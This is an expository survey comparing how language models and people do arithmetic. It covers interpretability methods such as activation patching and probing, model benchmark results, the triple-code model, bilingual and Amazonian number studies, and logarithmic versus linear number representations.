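# Arithmetic in language models and in people: mechanisms compared

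## What is being compared, and by what methods

Psychologists have long studied mental arithmetic by timing people and recording their mistakes, and neuroscientists have added brain recordings and studies of patients with brain damage. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now offer a second kind of system to study. They learn from text to predict what comes next, and in the process they learn to complete "36 + 59 =" with "95", though nobody has programmed a method for doing so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, took up arithmetic because each problem has a definite right answer and several quite different ways to reach it.

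A person and a model that both answer 95 may or may not have anything else in common. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) sort such questions by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. People and models plainly differ in their physical parts, so any similarity beyond the shared answer must lie in their behaviour, how they represent numbers, or the steps they follow.

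### From "36 + 59 =" to an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind almost every current language model, first splits its input into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list. Models split numbers differently, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day point out in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a single token for every whole number of up to three digits, so "36 + 59 =" becomes four tokens. Alibaba's Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, so the same text becomes six tokens.

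The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, for each token. That vector starts off the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer of the network adds its output. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

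h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream as it comes in. Because the parts only ever add, the final vector equals the original one plus a sum of separate contributions, and researchers can ask what each part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies over. Each MLP neuron works at one position at a time. It activates for some patterns in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in the simplest setting the highest-scoring token becomes the answer.

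In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, copy the operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign. There, the MLPs in the second half of the network raise the score of the right answer. Anthropic's researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, computes 36 + 59.

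### Testing what a part does

The main tool behind the Llama3-8B finding is activation patching: replacing an internal activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the one from another input, to see what it causes. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. Then they ran the first prompt again with one component's activation swapped in from the second. If the component matters, 158 becomes less likely or 38 more likely. They scored the effect as

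E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

with P the probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it, and averaged over many pairs of prompts.

Ablation is blunter. The experimenter switches a component off, or fixes it at its average value, and looks at what the model loses. Ablating everything except a chosen set of components tests whether that set, the circuit, can do the job alone. Its faithfulness is

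F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where NL is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every component sits at its average. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operations, and the score stayed high when the team kept only 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, about 1.5% of them. That looks unusually good. Barez and colleagues, who use a somewhat different yardstick, put the typical circuit at 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. But Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the figure describes how the circuit supports right answers and leaves open where the wrong ones come from.

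Probes establish less than patching does. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity out of a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position in Llama3-8B to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes did well only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. This fits the patching results, since in those layers the circuit contains only MLPs.

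Without the patching, the probe could not have shown that the model uses the information the probe reads. That information may be left over from earlier processing and never used later. Or the probe may detect something that only correlates with its target. For example, a probe for "the sum is over 100" might be reading whether the first number is large. A flexible enough probe could also learn to do the addition itself, given activations that hold only 36 and 59. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

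A better remedy is to intervene. In amnesic probing, a method that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter removes the probe's direction w from the activation h,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the property matters to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a similar result by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can succeed on properties the model does not need at all. When nothing changes after the removal, the evidence is weaker, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

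### How researchers study people

Researchers can't replace one thought with another while a person is doing a sum, so the human evidence is more indirect. Much of it consists of response times, measured from when a problem appears to when the person speaks or presses a key. Small differences in response time between problems give clues to how people solve them. When people compare two numbers, they are faster and more accurate the further apart the numbers are, which psychologists call the distance effect. Comparison also gets harder as the numbers get larger, which is called the size effect. Krajcsi and Kojouharova note in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (2026) that researchers treat these two effects as critical for identifying how people represent number. A single pass through a standard transformer has no direct equivalent of response time, since it runs the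 same number of layers for an easy sum as for a hard one. The nearest substitute is the length of a model's written reasoning.

Errors are easier to compare between language models and people. Someone who answers 85 to 36 + 59 has probably dropped the carry, while 94 looks more like a counting slip.

Neuroscientists record single neurons with electrodes, mostly in animals and sometimes in patients who have electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but measures blood oxygen, so each point in the image pools the activity of many neurons. Researchers can work around this by using adaptation, in which a region's response falls when a stimulus repeats and recovers when the stimulus changes in a way the region distinguishes. *A comes before B, like 1 comes before 2* uses adaptation to test whether the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head,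 responds to order in letters as well as in numbers. Recording and imaging have the same weakness as probes, because a signal that follows the size of a number may play no part in computing the sum.

If one patient loses the ability to multiply after a stroke but can still subtract, and another can still multiply but not subtract, the two operations probably rely on at least partly separate machinery. Ablation in a model follows the same logic with far better control, because the experimenter chooses which part to disable, tests the same model before and after, and can undo the damage. A stroke damages whatever the affected blood vessel supplied, and patients may have found ways around the loss before anyone tests them.

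### In the head, on paper, with a calculator

Any comparison also has to specify the conditions under which the model works. In single-pass arithmetic, the model answers without writing intermediate steps or using tools. This is its counterpart of mental arithmetic, although an answer of several tokens takes one pass per token. Step-by-step reasoning is closer to using pencil and paper, because the model writes intermediate results and reads them back. With a calculator or a short program, the model only has to set up the problem and copy the result.

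*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the condition matters. It tests eight models from 2025 on problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, running several of them both with long reasoning and with little or none. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers, first without and then with reasoning, and the average number of tokens the model generated per multiplication.

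| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 → 98.4 | 14.2 → 97.8 | 6.6 → 91.4 | 21 → 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 → 92.4 | 20.2 → 63.6 | 16.4 → 54.0 | 12 → 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 → 92.0 | 18.2 → 64.2 | 15.6 → 47.0 | 22 → 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 → 91.0 | 20.6 → 42.2 | 21.8 → 48.0 | 101 → 11,901 |

Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use tools but could not verify that the closed ones, GPT-5 and Gemini, complied, so those scores are upper bounds on performance without tools.

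Newer models have nearly closed the gap when they can write out their steps. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems in the autumn of 2026, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. But writing helps only models that can carry out the steps reliably. The small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the problems when it answered directly and 3 when it reasoned first.

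Models do even better with tools, though they still make some mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Its remaining mistakes came from not calling the tool or from miscopying its output.

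Small models without tools or written steps are still poor at arithmetic that a patient ten-year-old can do on paper. Bolton and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 26.5% of the time, and Google's Gemma-4-E2B did so 2.6% of the time. Qwen's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average across all the problems in the test. Most of what researchers know about circuits comes from open models answering without tools or written steps, so it describes mental arithmetic and may have little to do with how GPT-6.1 Sol works through a 20-digit product.

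### Five ways to match

Two systems can give the same answers, make the same errors, find the same problems hard, represent numbers in the same way, or go through the same steps. Each of these similarities needs its own evidence, though people tend to infer from matching answers that the steps match too.

Mohsenvand's own system shows how little correct answers tell us about the method used. It solved all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol, with a version of the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B that Mohsenvand had trained to look at three cells of a worksheet at a time and output a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program moves the view. This system follows the schoolbook method by construction, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two almost identical scores. Systems with similar scores can also make different kinds of errors. In the multiplication tests of Bolton and colleagues,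 Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B got 60.8% and 56.4% right, but when they got the tens digit wrong, the larger model's digit was correctly odd or even much more often than the smaller model's.

A model can make the same kinds of errors as people and still differ in when it makes them. In long additions tested by Bie and colleagues, 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes were misaligned columns or missed or needless carries, which are also familiar from schoolchildren's work. But GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each, and there is no reason to expect that pattern in a child.

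A shared pattern of difficulty is better evidence, and psychologists have relied on it heavily, but it can have more than one source. *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2016) compared two accounts of how people judge which of two written numbers is larger. In one, people hold numbers as imprecise magnitudes; in the other, they hold them as separate nodes in a network of associations, rather like words. Both accounts fitted the distance and size effects equally well, but the size effect depended mainly on how often people meet each digit. Ku and colleagues describe something similar in GPT-4, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Even within people, effects that look the same can have different causes. *Symbolic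 number comparison and number priming* (Krajcsi and Szűcs, 2022) measured the ordinary distance effect and a priming effect, in which a number is easier to process just after a nearby number. Both measurements were reliable, but the two effects were not strongly correlated.

The last gap lies between representation and steps. Two children may both think of 36 as three tens and six ones, and one adds the tens first while the other adds 60 and takes away 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a case like this in small networks that they had trained to add modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. The networks placed the numbers on circles, with the number a at the angle 2πka/59 for some whole number k. Some of them then added the two angles, as on a clock face, which requires multiplying coordinates:

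cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Other networks took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and worked out the answer from its direction. This "Pizza" method needs only absolute values, but it works poorly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then near the centre and has almost no direction. The score for the right answer should therefore be multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, and Zhong and colleagues saw that dependence on a − b in networks whose attention they had held constant.

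Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped all the neurons that serve one representation, compared hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. If they are right, the example does not accurately describe those networks. Mathematically, though, both recipes still start from the same circle and can reach the right sum, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not establish how the model adds.

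## Spoken, written and magnitude codes for number, and the role of language

People can hold a number such as 36 as two written digits, as the words "thirty-six", or as a rough sense of its size. The best-known account of how these forms work together is the triple-code model, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992 and developed with Laurent Cohen in 1995. On this account, people do much of their exact arithmetic in words. Language models also learn from words, but this does not by itself show that their arithmetic is verbal.

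### Three codes and the routes between them

Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, gives each code its own form, brain areas and tasks.

| Code | Form of the number | Proposed brain areas | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Arabic | A string of digits | Inferior occipito-temporal cortex (low at the back of the brain), both sides | Calculating with several digits; telling odd from even |
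| Verbal | A sequence of words | Language areas of the left hemisphere | Recalling memorised facts such as "nine times nine, eighty-one" |
| Magnitude | A point on a number line | Inferior parietal cortex, both sides | Judging which number is larger, or whether two are close |

The magnitude code is where the approximate number system, the capacity of people and animals to judge quantity roughly without symbols, enters the model.

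In the left hemisphere, routes connect every pair of codes in both directions. One route links digits directly to words, so someone can read "36" aloud without thinking about how large it is. *Numbers and Language* (2018), a review, lists this direct route among the field's findings and the nature of the quantity system among its open questions. The right hemisphere has digit and magnitude codes but no verbal code. Fibres between the hemispheres connect the two digit areas, and other fibres connect the two magnitude areas. Frontal regions set the goal and choose the route.

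This wiring gives a person two ways to solve 4 + 2. On the direct route, the person turns the digits into "four plus two", and verbal memory completes the phrase with "six". This works only for additions and multiplications the person knows by heart. A memorised product such as 6 × 8 therefore counts as a verbal task even when the problem and answer are both written in digits. On the indirect route, the person turns the digits into magnitudes, combines them, and then finds the word for the result. Dehaene expects people to use this route when they have no memorised answer, most typically in subtraction.

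Much of the support for the model comes from patients who lose one kind of arithmetic and keep another. Dehaene also cites brain imaging in which parts of the parietal cortex became active when people compared a digit with 5, multiplied it by 3 or subtracted it from 11, but showed little or no activity when they only named it. The multiplication result fits slightly less well, because the model assigns multiplication facts to verbal memory. However, Dehaene holds that people convert digits to quantities automatically, which could explain the activity even if multiplying does not require that conversion.

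In another experiment, people compared numbers while Dehaene recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The signal over the parietal cortex depended on how far apart the numbers were, but not on whether people saw digits or words. This is what one would expect if people convert both notations into the same magnitude code. However, scalp recordings are coarse and could miss a difference between neighbouring groups of neurons.

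### Learning sums in two languages

If people store exact facts as words, someone who learns a sum in Russian should be slower to recall it in English. Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues tested this in a 1999 study. According to MIT News, people fluent in Russian and English learned additions in one language and then answered them in both. They solved exact problems such as 57 + 43 faster in the language they had trained in, whether it was their first or second. The language made no difference for approximate answers.

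*Language and number* (Spelke and Tsivkin, 2001) describes in full three such experiments, each with eight Russian-speaking students who had learned English in their teens or later. In the first, the students practised adding 54 to a dozen numbers in one language and adding 63 in the other. They also learned sums in base 6 and base 8, and estimated cube roots and logarithms. A computer showed each problem and two possible answers in words, and the students pressed a key to choose one. After two days of training, they took tests on everything in both languages. Switching language slowed them on the exact sums, in base 10 and in the unfamiliar bases, but not on the estimates.

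Spelke and Tsivkin tested whether the students needed more time to read number words that they had not practised in the second language. During training, they used half the numbers in both languages, in different problems. The extra practice did not make students faster in the untrained language, where they took 2.8 seconds on problems with those numbers and 2.7 seconds on the others.

Cube roots also differ from sums in that they start from one number instead of two, and the answers were small. So in the second experiment, two groups of four students did the same two-digit additions. One group chose between the exact sum and a number 10 away from it. The other chose between the nearest multiple of 10 and a number 30 away from that. Only the exact group was slower after a switch of language. It was also slower on new sums than on trained ones, while the approximate group was equally fast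 on both.

Spelke and Tsivkin attribute the difference to how people represent approximate numbers, as overlapping blurs on a number line, so that learning about one number carries over to its neighbours. But the approximate group may never have memorised any answers and may have estimated afresh each time. Spelke and Tsivkin reply that this group gained at least as much from training as the exact group. That doesn't rule out this possibility, because people can get faster at estimating without memorising any estimates, and that skill would also carry over to new problems and to another language.

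Multiplication did not fit the pattern, because students were slower in the untrained language for approximate products as well as exact ones. However, they made so many errors on the approximate products that Spelke and Tsivkin drew no strong conclusion. Dehaene had already suggested that people can add magnitudes but not multiply them. If so, people would need some verbal steps even to estimate a product.

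In the third experiment, the students did no calculation. They learned invented history and geography lessons, which included facts such as when and where a band of farmers met. They recalled exact numbers better in the language of the lesson, but recalled non-numerical facts equally well in both languages. The disadvantage of switching languages therefore seems to come from storing exact numbers, regardless of how people later use them.

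The 1999 study also included brain scans. For 3 + 4, people chose between 7 and 5 in the exact task and between 8 and 2 in the approximate task. Approximation produced more activity in the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain. Exact addition produced more in the left frontal lobe, in an area usually active when people retrieve well-learned verbal facts. Later work on memorised multiplication also suggests a link between arithmetic facts and language. In *Early Learning Shapes the Memory Networks for Arithmetic*, bilingual adults who had learned arithmetic in only one language judged whether answers were correct. Their brain responses were larger and more finely graded when the problems appeared in that language.

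All this is good evidence that language plays some part in exact arithmetic. But the training study had tiny groups and presented every problem in words, which may have pushed the students towards a verbal method. People who read a problem in digits, such as "54 + 48", might rely on language less.

### Doing without number words

Speakers of languages with few or no number words offer a stronger test of the role of language. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, studied speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no words for numbers above 5. The speakers could approximately compare and add quantities far larger than they could name, but they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers larger than 4 or 5.

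The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have even fewer words for quantity. Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, published the same year, reported that they did very poorly on numerical tasks with more than three objects. The spread of their answers grew in proportion to the quantity (a constant coefficient of variation). People who count make different errors, such as skipping an object, so Gordon concluded that the Pirahã were probably estimating.

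Gordon described the Pirahã number system as "one-two-many". Frank, Gibson and colleagues (2008) found that the language lacks even a word for "one". The words had looked like numerals because earlier researchers had asked about quantities in increasing order. Science News' *Numbers beyond words* reports that when the number of spools of thread decreased, speakers used the supposed word for "one" for anything from one to six spools. Yet when 14 adults saw a line of one to ten spools and had to lay out as many balloons, they almost always got the number right. They made errors when they had to remember the quantity.

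If people can match eight spools exactly without a word for eight, they don't need the word to grasp that two sets are equal, but they may need it to remember the quantity once the spools are out of sight. However, the matching result is disputed, because another team later repeated the task and found that Pirahã speakers could not consistently match more than three objects, even with nothing to remember.

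Researchers can also study the same question by keeping English speakers from using their number words. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people a verbal task to perform while they dealt with quantities. The participants fell back on the same kind of estimation as the Pirahã. They had known exact numbers since childhood, so they had lost a means of keeping track rather than the concept itself. In a review of the cross-cultural work, Frank likewise argues that numerals give people a way to store and manipulate exact quantities.

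The researchers disagreed about what the Amazonian results show about the people tested. In American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, Pica attributes the Mundurukú's lower scores in exact subtraction to performance, which depends on having a counting system. He reads Gordon as claiming a difference in competence, the underlying capacity for number, and strongly rejects that claim. Dehaene thinks they exaggerate the opposition and regards counting as a tool that the Mundurukú have not invented.

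The interference study and the invented history lessons both support the view that words help people remember exact numbers. Neither can show whether a child could form the idea of exactly eight without ever learning to count, because the adults in both had already learned. The Amazonian comparisons address this question more directly, but the French speakers in Pica and colleagues' study had schooling and daily practice with numbers as well as number words, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

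### Digits and words inside a language model

A model trained only on text receives no spoken numbers or images of objects. Its vocabulary has different tokens for "36" and "thirty-six", so it starts with separate vectors for digits and words. To resemble the triple-code model, it would also need a representation of size that both notations map to, and different kinds of task would have to depend on different codes.

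In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for shared structure in four models, including Google's early BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. They gave the models sentences such as "The number after two is three", with the numbers 1 to 9 written as digits or as English words, and recorded the activations at the number. In BERT, digits and words lay in separate regions, each with the numbers in order. In Qwen2.5-Math, the two layouts were nearly parallel, and a single direction separated odd from even numbers in both notations. That direction was almost at right angles (88.8°) to the direction for size.

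Separate regions do not rule out a shared code. Suppose the layouts were exactly parallel, so that one fixed vector d leads from each digit n to its word:

v(n, word) = v(n, digit) + d

A later part of the network that reads the activations along a direction w, with w·d = 0, would then get

w·v(n, word) = w·v(n, digit)

and could not tell "three" from "3". It would have a measure of size that ignored notation, which is what Dehaene proposes for the parietal cortex. But Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether any part of the network reads them that way. Their sentences also supplied every number, so the models had nothing to calculate.

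Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, did test calculation, in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They presented the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. In all three formats the answer was a numeral of one token. How well the models multiplied depended heavily on the format, as the percentages of correct answers on 2,520 problems show:

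| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

Such gaps could arise because the model has a separate circuit for each format, or because one circuit receives worse input from some formats than from others. To find out, Naganna and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B by their effect on the answer, separately for each format. They picked 2,000 candidates per layer with a quick approximation to activation patching, then patched those one at a time. The three rankings agreed most on about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less further down the rankings.

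They then kept only the shared neurons in those layers and fixed the others at their average values. For addition and subtraction, the model performed almost as well as normal once the shared set was large enough. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format, such as code, but got wrong as symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. Divisions improved by about 90% when the activations came from word problems, and less consistently when they came from code. Copying the activations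 of random neurons instead corrected almost no errors.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The first part of this conclusion needs care because these neurons sit late in the network, where the answer forms, so copying their activations may simply supply the answer. The repair shows that later layers use these activations in the same way in both formats, but not why the failed run produced the wrong ones. The cause may lie in earlier layers or in attention, neither of which the experiment changed.

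Work that Naganna and colleagues summarise makes it plausible that the cause lies before the calculation. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of attention connections carries the operands to the last position in plain sums, but that this set is not enough for word problems or code. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models turn a word problem into an abstract form of the operation before they compute the result. The formats may therefore need different processing at first and share only the calculation.

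The neurons shared between formats often behave somewhat differently in each. Naganna and colleagues labelled them by the kinds of numerical pattern they respond to, such as an answer within a certain range. A neuron often had several labels, and these overlapped well between formats, but only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three. This share ranged from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition.

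The arrangement in Llama-3-8B looks a little like Dehaene's, with separate input routes and a common core, but its shared neurons produce the exact answer. In people, the code that digits and words share is supposed to be approximate, while memorised exact facts are verbal. Since the model's answer is always a numeral, its shared neurons may be closer to a digit code than to a sense of magnitude.

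### Is a text-trained model's arithmetic all verbal?

The claim that models learn number only from text, so all their arithmetic is verbal, rests on three premises:

1. A language model's only source of information about number is text.
2. Everything that text conveys about number is verbal.
3. A system that learns from verbal material can calculate only verbally.

The first premise is true of Llama-3-8B and the other text-only models in these experiments, but not of the many newer models that also train on images, which show sets of objects.

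The second premise is plausible only if "verbal" covers every kind of written symbol, because in the triple-code model digits are not verbal and have a code and brain areas of their own. Text is full of digits, in tables, prices and computer code as well as in sentences. It also contains much indirect information about size, because writers put numbers in order and say which of two things is larger. The ordered layouts that Hu and colleagues found suggest that models learn some of this. Text can't supply the experience of seeing that one pile is bigger than another, and the Mundurukú results suggest that people can do approximate arithmetic without number words.

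The problem with the third premise is that it infers how a system works from what it learns from. If verbal arithmetic means completing a memorised phrase, as it does in the triple-code model, the premise fails for long sums. There are about 10³⁰ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to 15 digits, so a model can have seen almost none of them in training. Yet in tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 got most such additions and subtractions right, even with little or no reasoning. Neurons that respond to a range of answers also look like parts of a calculation and have no obvious use in reciting a phrase. Recall remains a good explanation for 6 × 8, which appears often in text.

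If any calculation learned from text counts as verbal, the conclusion is true by definition, and no experiment on the model could count against it. It is more useful to ask whether a model's arithmetic depends on the language of the problem. Following the bilingual study, researchers could train a model in Russian on new exact sums, approximate sums and non-numerical facts, then test it in English. The non-numerical facts are essential because a model might transfer new facts of any kind poorly between languages. If performance dropped only on the exact sums, the model would show the same pattern as Spelke and Tsivkin's students. The repairs in Llama-3-8B give only weak reason to expect some transfer, since those formats all led to the same numerals, whereas the bilingual students had to get from "сорок восемь" to "forty-eight".

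## Approximate magnitude and the compressed number line

People can see that a bowl of 60 nuts holds more than a bowl of 40 without counting either. They do this with the approximate number system, whose precision follows Weber's law. Ernst Weber proposed the law in the nineteenth century for judgements of weight and other physical quantities. The smallest difference ΔS that someone can detect is a constant fraction of the starting quantity S:

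ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 dots from 10, or 120 from 100, where "just" usually means being right about 75% of the time. According to *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a study of counting in models that process images, the size and density of the objects also affect people's estimates, so experimenters have to control for both.

### Comparing digits

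Written digits seem to call for something else, because an educated adult has no doubt that 9 is larger than 8. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, considered several ways in which people might decide. They might remember an inequality sign for every pair of digits, count the steps between the two, or compare digits much as they compare the lengths of two lines. Counting the steps should take longer for digits that are further apart, but people were faster on those. Their response times closely fitted an equation that the psychologist A. T. Welford had proposed for comparing physical magnitudes,

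RT = a + b · log( x / (x − y) )

where x is the larger number, y is the smaller, and a and b are constants. Since x / (x − y) equals 1 / (1 − y/x), the predicted time depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The logarithm is 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9.

The equation covers the distance effect, the size effect (people are slower to compare 8 and 9 than 1 and 2) and the ratio effect (comparison gets faster as x/y grows). Researchers have since found the distance effect with two-digit numbers, patterns of dots and objects whose sizes people compare from memory. In *Is three greater than five*, the numerical distance between two digits affected how quickly people judged which was physically larger on the screen, even though the digits' values were irrelevant to the task.

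### From ratios to a code

The ratio effect is a fact about people's choices and how long they take. It is tempting to infer that people also hold numbers on a compressed number line, where 1 and 2 are as far apart as 10 and 20, and that they compare numbers by their positions on it. Neither conclusion follows directly. Suppose each number n sits at log n, and every position has the same amount of blur, σ. The gap between two numbers, relative to their combined blur, is then

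d = log(x/y) / (√2 σ)

Now suppose that the spacing is even, but the blur grows in proportion to the number, as w·n. With r = x/y, the gap becomes

d = (x − y) / (w √(x² + y²)) = (r − 1) / (w √(r² + 1))

Both formulas depend only on the ratio, and they give nearly the same values when the ratio is close to 1. This makes it hard to tell from comparison tasks whether the number line is compressed or evenly spaced with blur that increases with the size of the number.

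Other evidence favours a compressed number line in people. Young children and adults with little schooling tend to space numbers logarithmically when they place them on a line, as AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) recount in *Number Representations in LLMs*. However, schooling makes the spacing more even, so the placements partly reflect what people have learned about number lines. Recordings from number-tuned neurons in monkeys also point to a compressed code.

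Testing whether such a code causes people's choices is harder, because experimenters can't shift someone's sense of 8 towards 9 and see whether the answer changes. The case that it does is reasonably good for dots, because people who don't count them have little else to go on. It is weaker for digits, because a network of associations explained the distance and size effects just as well in experiments by Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova.

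### Why a code might be logarithmic

Efficient coding offers a reason for a brain or a network to compress number in the first place. A system that can distinguish only a limited number of levels conveys the most information if it uses them all equally often, so it should devote more levels to common quantities. If p(s) is how often a quantity s occurs, and r(s) is its position in the code, then

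r′(s) ∝ p(s)

Suppose that p(s) ∝ 1/s, so that 10 occurs a tenth as often as 1. Integrating gives r(s) ∝ log s. The smallest detectable difference is the change in s that moves the code by one level. That change is proportional to 1/r′(s), and therefore to s, which is Weber's law.

Numbers in text come fairly close to this distribution. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77. For that exponent, the formula above gives r(n) ∝ n^0.23, which is heavily compressed but not quite logarithmic. The step from 100 to 1,000 is nearly three times as long as the step from 1 to 10 on this scale, compared with equally long on a logarithmic line and 100 times as long on an evenly spaced one.

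Language models are a useful test of this account. They learn from text in which numbers have roughly the right distribution, but they have no metabolism and no limit on how fast a neuron can fire. If they also develop a compressed code, those biological constraints are not necessary for one.

### Logarithmic or linear?

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models compress the number line. AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models lists such as "7=7, 104=104, 12=12, 995=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers tested were 1 to 20 and clusters around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the activations vary most, and measured the gaps between clusters along it. Their scaling index is the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. An index of 1 means logarithmic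 spacing, 10 means even spacing, and below 1 means more compression than a logarithm.

They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a direction that follows the numbers' actual values. The results were quite different:

| Model | Index with PCA | Index with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
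| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every index is far closer to 1 than to 10. The index for Llama-3.1-8B means little because the numbers were poorly ordered along that direction (a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other models). Length could also explain some of the compression, since larger numbers have more digits. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random letter strings of similar lengths. The strings generally formed a less orderly line than the numbers, but in Pythia-2.8B their index was 0.53, almost the same as the index for numbers.

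The title of Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, suggests the opposite result. They gave addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits to Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models, and trained probes of the form

log₂ n ≈ w·h + b

where h is the activation. They used the logarithm because the numbers covered such a wide range. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, and more flexible probes did no better. "Linear" therefore describes how the probe reads the activation, but what it reads is a logarithm. Cacioli nevertheless cites this work as finding that the numbers fit a linear target better than a logarithmic one.

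A smooth logarithmic code could satisfy even a probe for n itself over a short range, because

log(n + Δ) ≈ log n + Δ/n

when Δ is much smaller than n. Between 500 and 520, for example, a logarithmic line is almost evenly spaced. PLS can produce a similar impression over a wide range. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so there may be some direction along which the numbers are more evenly spaced than along the main one.

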